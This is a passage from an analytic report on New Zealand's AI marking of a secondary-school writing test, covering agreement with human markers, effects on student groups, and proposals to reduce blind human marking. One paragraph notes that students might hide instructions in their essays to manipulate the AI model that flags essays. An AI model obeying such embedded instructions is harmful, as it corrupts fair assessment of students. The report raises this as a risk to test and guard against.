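In September 2025, 1,360 of the flagged scripts were empty and needed no marker, and Dong and Darr suggest that software could pick these out beforehand. They also doubt whether the flag catches a student who copies out the question or the marking criteria, since the copied text is on topic. They do not report agreement separately for flagged scripts, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the flag finds the essays that the engine marks badly.

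The new engine also introduced the risk of prompt injection, in which a student hides instructions to the AI in an essay. In 2025 NZQA said that this could not affect its scoring. The in-house system still scores essays with a model trained on human marks, but it uses a chatbot-style model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to flag essays that are off topic or suggest harm. Dong and Darr warn that a student might be able to manipulate the flagging through prompt injection, although few students are likely to know how it works.

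Dong and Darr also warn that agreement on these selected scripts is not an estimate of performance on all scripts. NZQA quotes their results on its website without this warning. About 38,500 scripts had no human mark, and human and AI marks could agree more or less often on the selected scripts than on the rest. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, possibly with two human markers. If people marked 1,000 of the 38,500 and reversed the result on 20, NZQA could estimate that about 770 students in the whole group had a doubtful result, with a range of roughly 500 to 1,200.

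### What the May 2026 marks show

The in-house engine matched the human markers exactly on 79.6% of rubric scores but on 40.1% of totals out of 16. These figures are consistent, because four independent scores that each match 79.6% of the time will all match about 40% of the time. The engine came within one point on 99.8% of rubric scores and 84.5% of totals. Dong and Darr do not report how often the engine and the markers agreed on Achieved or Not Achieved, so their review has no figure to compare with the pilot's 80%, which came from a different engine.

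The 79.6% is less impressive than it sounds because people in this sample mostly gave 2 for accuracy and 3 for everything else. Dong and Darr's published counts imply that a program that gave every essay those scores, without reading it, would have matched people exactly on 70% of rubric scores. It would have come within one point on 95%, comfortably beating the target NZQA set for the pilot. The engine's average QWK of 0.763 is better evidence that it can tell essays apart, because the same program would have a QWK of zero.

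The engine often fails to distinguish a 2 from a 3. Of the essays that a person gave a 2 for content, the engine gave only 38% a 2 and gave 52% a 3. Some of the human marks may have been too harsh, but the distinction matters because so many essays score in this range.

The engine's total for each piece of writing was, on average, 0.29 marks below the human markers'. Very large disagreements, of two points or more, occurred in only 254 of 129,624 rubric scores.

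#### Rubric elements that move together

A student can have good ideas but organise them badly, so content and structure should sometimes get different scores. Human markers distinguished between content, language and structure more than the engine did. The correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for the engine's rounded scores and 0.79 to 0.90 for its unrounded scores.

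Part of this difference may come from inconsistent human marking, which lowers correlations. Two people could mark the same sample to find out. If both give the same essays high marks for content and low marks for structure, the engine is missing a real difference between the two. This would matter more for feedback than for the overall result, since a student who fails needs to know what to work on.

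#### Groups of students

Dong and Darr found no substantial difference between student groups in how closely the engine agreed with human markers. Exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori students and 79.1% for non-Māori students, and 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. The gaps between groups' average scores were also similar under human and engine marking, differing by less than 0.06 points.

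However, the engine widened the existing gap in all 20 comparisons that Dong and Darr made by ethnicity and socio-economic group. The comparisons overlap, so they are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. If the differences are averages per rubric score, as they seem to be, they amount to about a quarter of a mark out of 32 for Pacific students. That is too small to matter for most students, but worth watching near the cut score.

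The agreement figures for the socio-economic groups look like a mistake. They are 70%, 74% and 73%, which can't average to the overall figure of 79.6%. The response counts don't match the May 2026 data either, and the figures may belong to September 2025. According to ClearPoint, NZQA has also not yet documented how large a difference between groups would lead it to act.

### Whether to stop blind marking near the cut score

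Because agreement is high, Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could have people mark fewer scripts near the cut score, or show markers the automated scores to review instead of having them mark blind. Scripts near the cut score make up about 60% of the human marking, so the first option could save a lot of work. The second may save less, because teaching assistants in the University of Michigan trial described earlier spent about as long grading with AI suggestions as without them.

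High agreement on rubric scores is weak support for either change, because a difference of one mark can reverse a result near the cut score. The engine's total typically differed from the human total by about 1.2 marks for each piece. If a human marker puts a student one mark above the cut score across both pieces, the engine's total would fall below the cut score about 40% of the time, assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution and that these two pieces alone decide the result.

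NZQA can get better evidence from marks it already has. For each distance from the cut score, it can count how often the blind human mark reversed the engine's result. If human markers reverse 30% of results within half a mark of the cut score but only 1% at the outer edge of the group, NZQA can safely stop human marking at the outer edge.

Replacing blind marking with review is riskier because reviewers would see the automated scores, which can pull their judgement towards a wrong mark, as the experiments in an earlier section found. NZQA has published nothing on how its markers respond to the scores. It would also lose its measure of independent agreement near the cut score, because an unchanged score would show only that the reviewer had accepted it. The agreement figures would probably rise even if the marking got worse.

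The change would also affect the engine's training. NZQA retrains the engine on human marks from these scripts, so if reviewers tend to leave its scores unchanged, NZQA will train the next version partly on the current version's errors.

NZQA could test the idea by choosing 1,000 of the 10,000 scripts at random for blind marking and having people review the rest. If blind marking reverses 20% of results and review reverses 8%, reviewers are leaving in place many results that a fresh marker would change. Some of the blind-marking reversals would be ordinary disagreement between people, so a second blind marker should check them. Until NZQA has run this test, it should keep using blind marking for scripts near the cut score.

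### Speed, and the teachers' union

NZQA's main argument for AI marking is speed. Klinkum expected marking time for the writing test to fall from nine weeks to five. NZQA says automated scoring and other changes brought results out 3.5 to 4.5 weeks earlier in 2025 than in 2024. This gives students who miss the standard more time to prepare for the next sitting with their teachers' help. NZQA did not expect to save money in the short to medium term, because connecting the system to its existing technology is expensive.

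This is a good argument for a test that students can retake within months. It requires the engine to mark only about as well as people do. But NZQA has not separated the effect of automated scoring from that of the other changes.

In September 2026 the Post Primary Teachers' Association, the union for secondary teachers, discussed a paper on AI marking at its conference. The Otago Daily Times reports that the paper accepted NZQA's claim of high accuracy on these tests but urged the union to oppose full automation of high-stakes marking. It argued that on complex work, AI agrees with human markers less than they agree with each other, and that AI may inflate grades or bunch them too closely. It called for AI to assist teachers, who would stay in control and accountable. Some members were more enthusiastic and expected AI to save teachers time.

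The objection about squeezed grades is weak for this test. In May 2026 the engine's rubric scores were spread only about 5% less than the human markers', and its totals were spread slightly more (an SD of 2.44 against 2.29). The objection is more relevant to the government's plans, because the education minister, Erica Stanford, wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking by 2028 even for assignments that schools have traditionally marked themselves. Dong and Darr say each new kind of assessment would need its own training data and tests.

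The union's other main objection is that marking helps teachers understand the standard and how students respond to it. According to the paper, the number of check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. NZQA told the minister in 2025 that markers gain insights they can use in their teaching. Reducing the marking near the cut score would probably lower the number of markers again, so NZQA should count this as a disadvantage of the proposal.

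The current process only partly meets the union's demand for teacher control. A person decides the result on about 30% of scripts, including those nearest the cut score, but most students pass or fail without a teacher reading their essays.

### What the trials left out

The 2024 pilot was large and protected students from the system's mistakes. It provided good evidence of how often the commercial engine agreed with people, but it had no reveal phase, so NZQA learnt nothing about whether markers would accept the engine's recommendations or trust them too much. Leaving out that phase was reasonable as long as markers worked blind, with no recommendation to accept or reject.

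NZQA could still have recorded why the marks differed. A marker's score replaces the engine's when the two differ, but the published results don't give reasons for the differences. The marker may have noticed that the essay was off topic, taken a stricter view of spelling, or made a mistake. NZCER singled out only extreme disagreements for a closer look, six in its first review and three in its second. A senior marker could read 200 scripts on which the human mark reversed the result, decide which mark was better, and assign each case one of the rejection codes described earlier.

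NZQA could use the same exercise to check for missing evidence, starting with the reconstructed answers. Straight after the test, it could ask a few hundred students to confirm that the saved text is the version they meant to submit. If 3% find a missing paragraph or an old draft, the human marks for those students are also wrong.

The pilot also used essays that students had written for human markers, so it could not show whether students would write differently for a machine. To find out, NZQA would need blind human marks on a random sample from each new sitting, including essays that the engine scores well above the pass mark.
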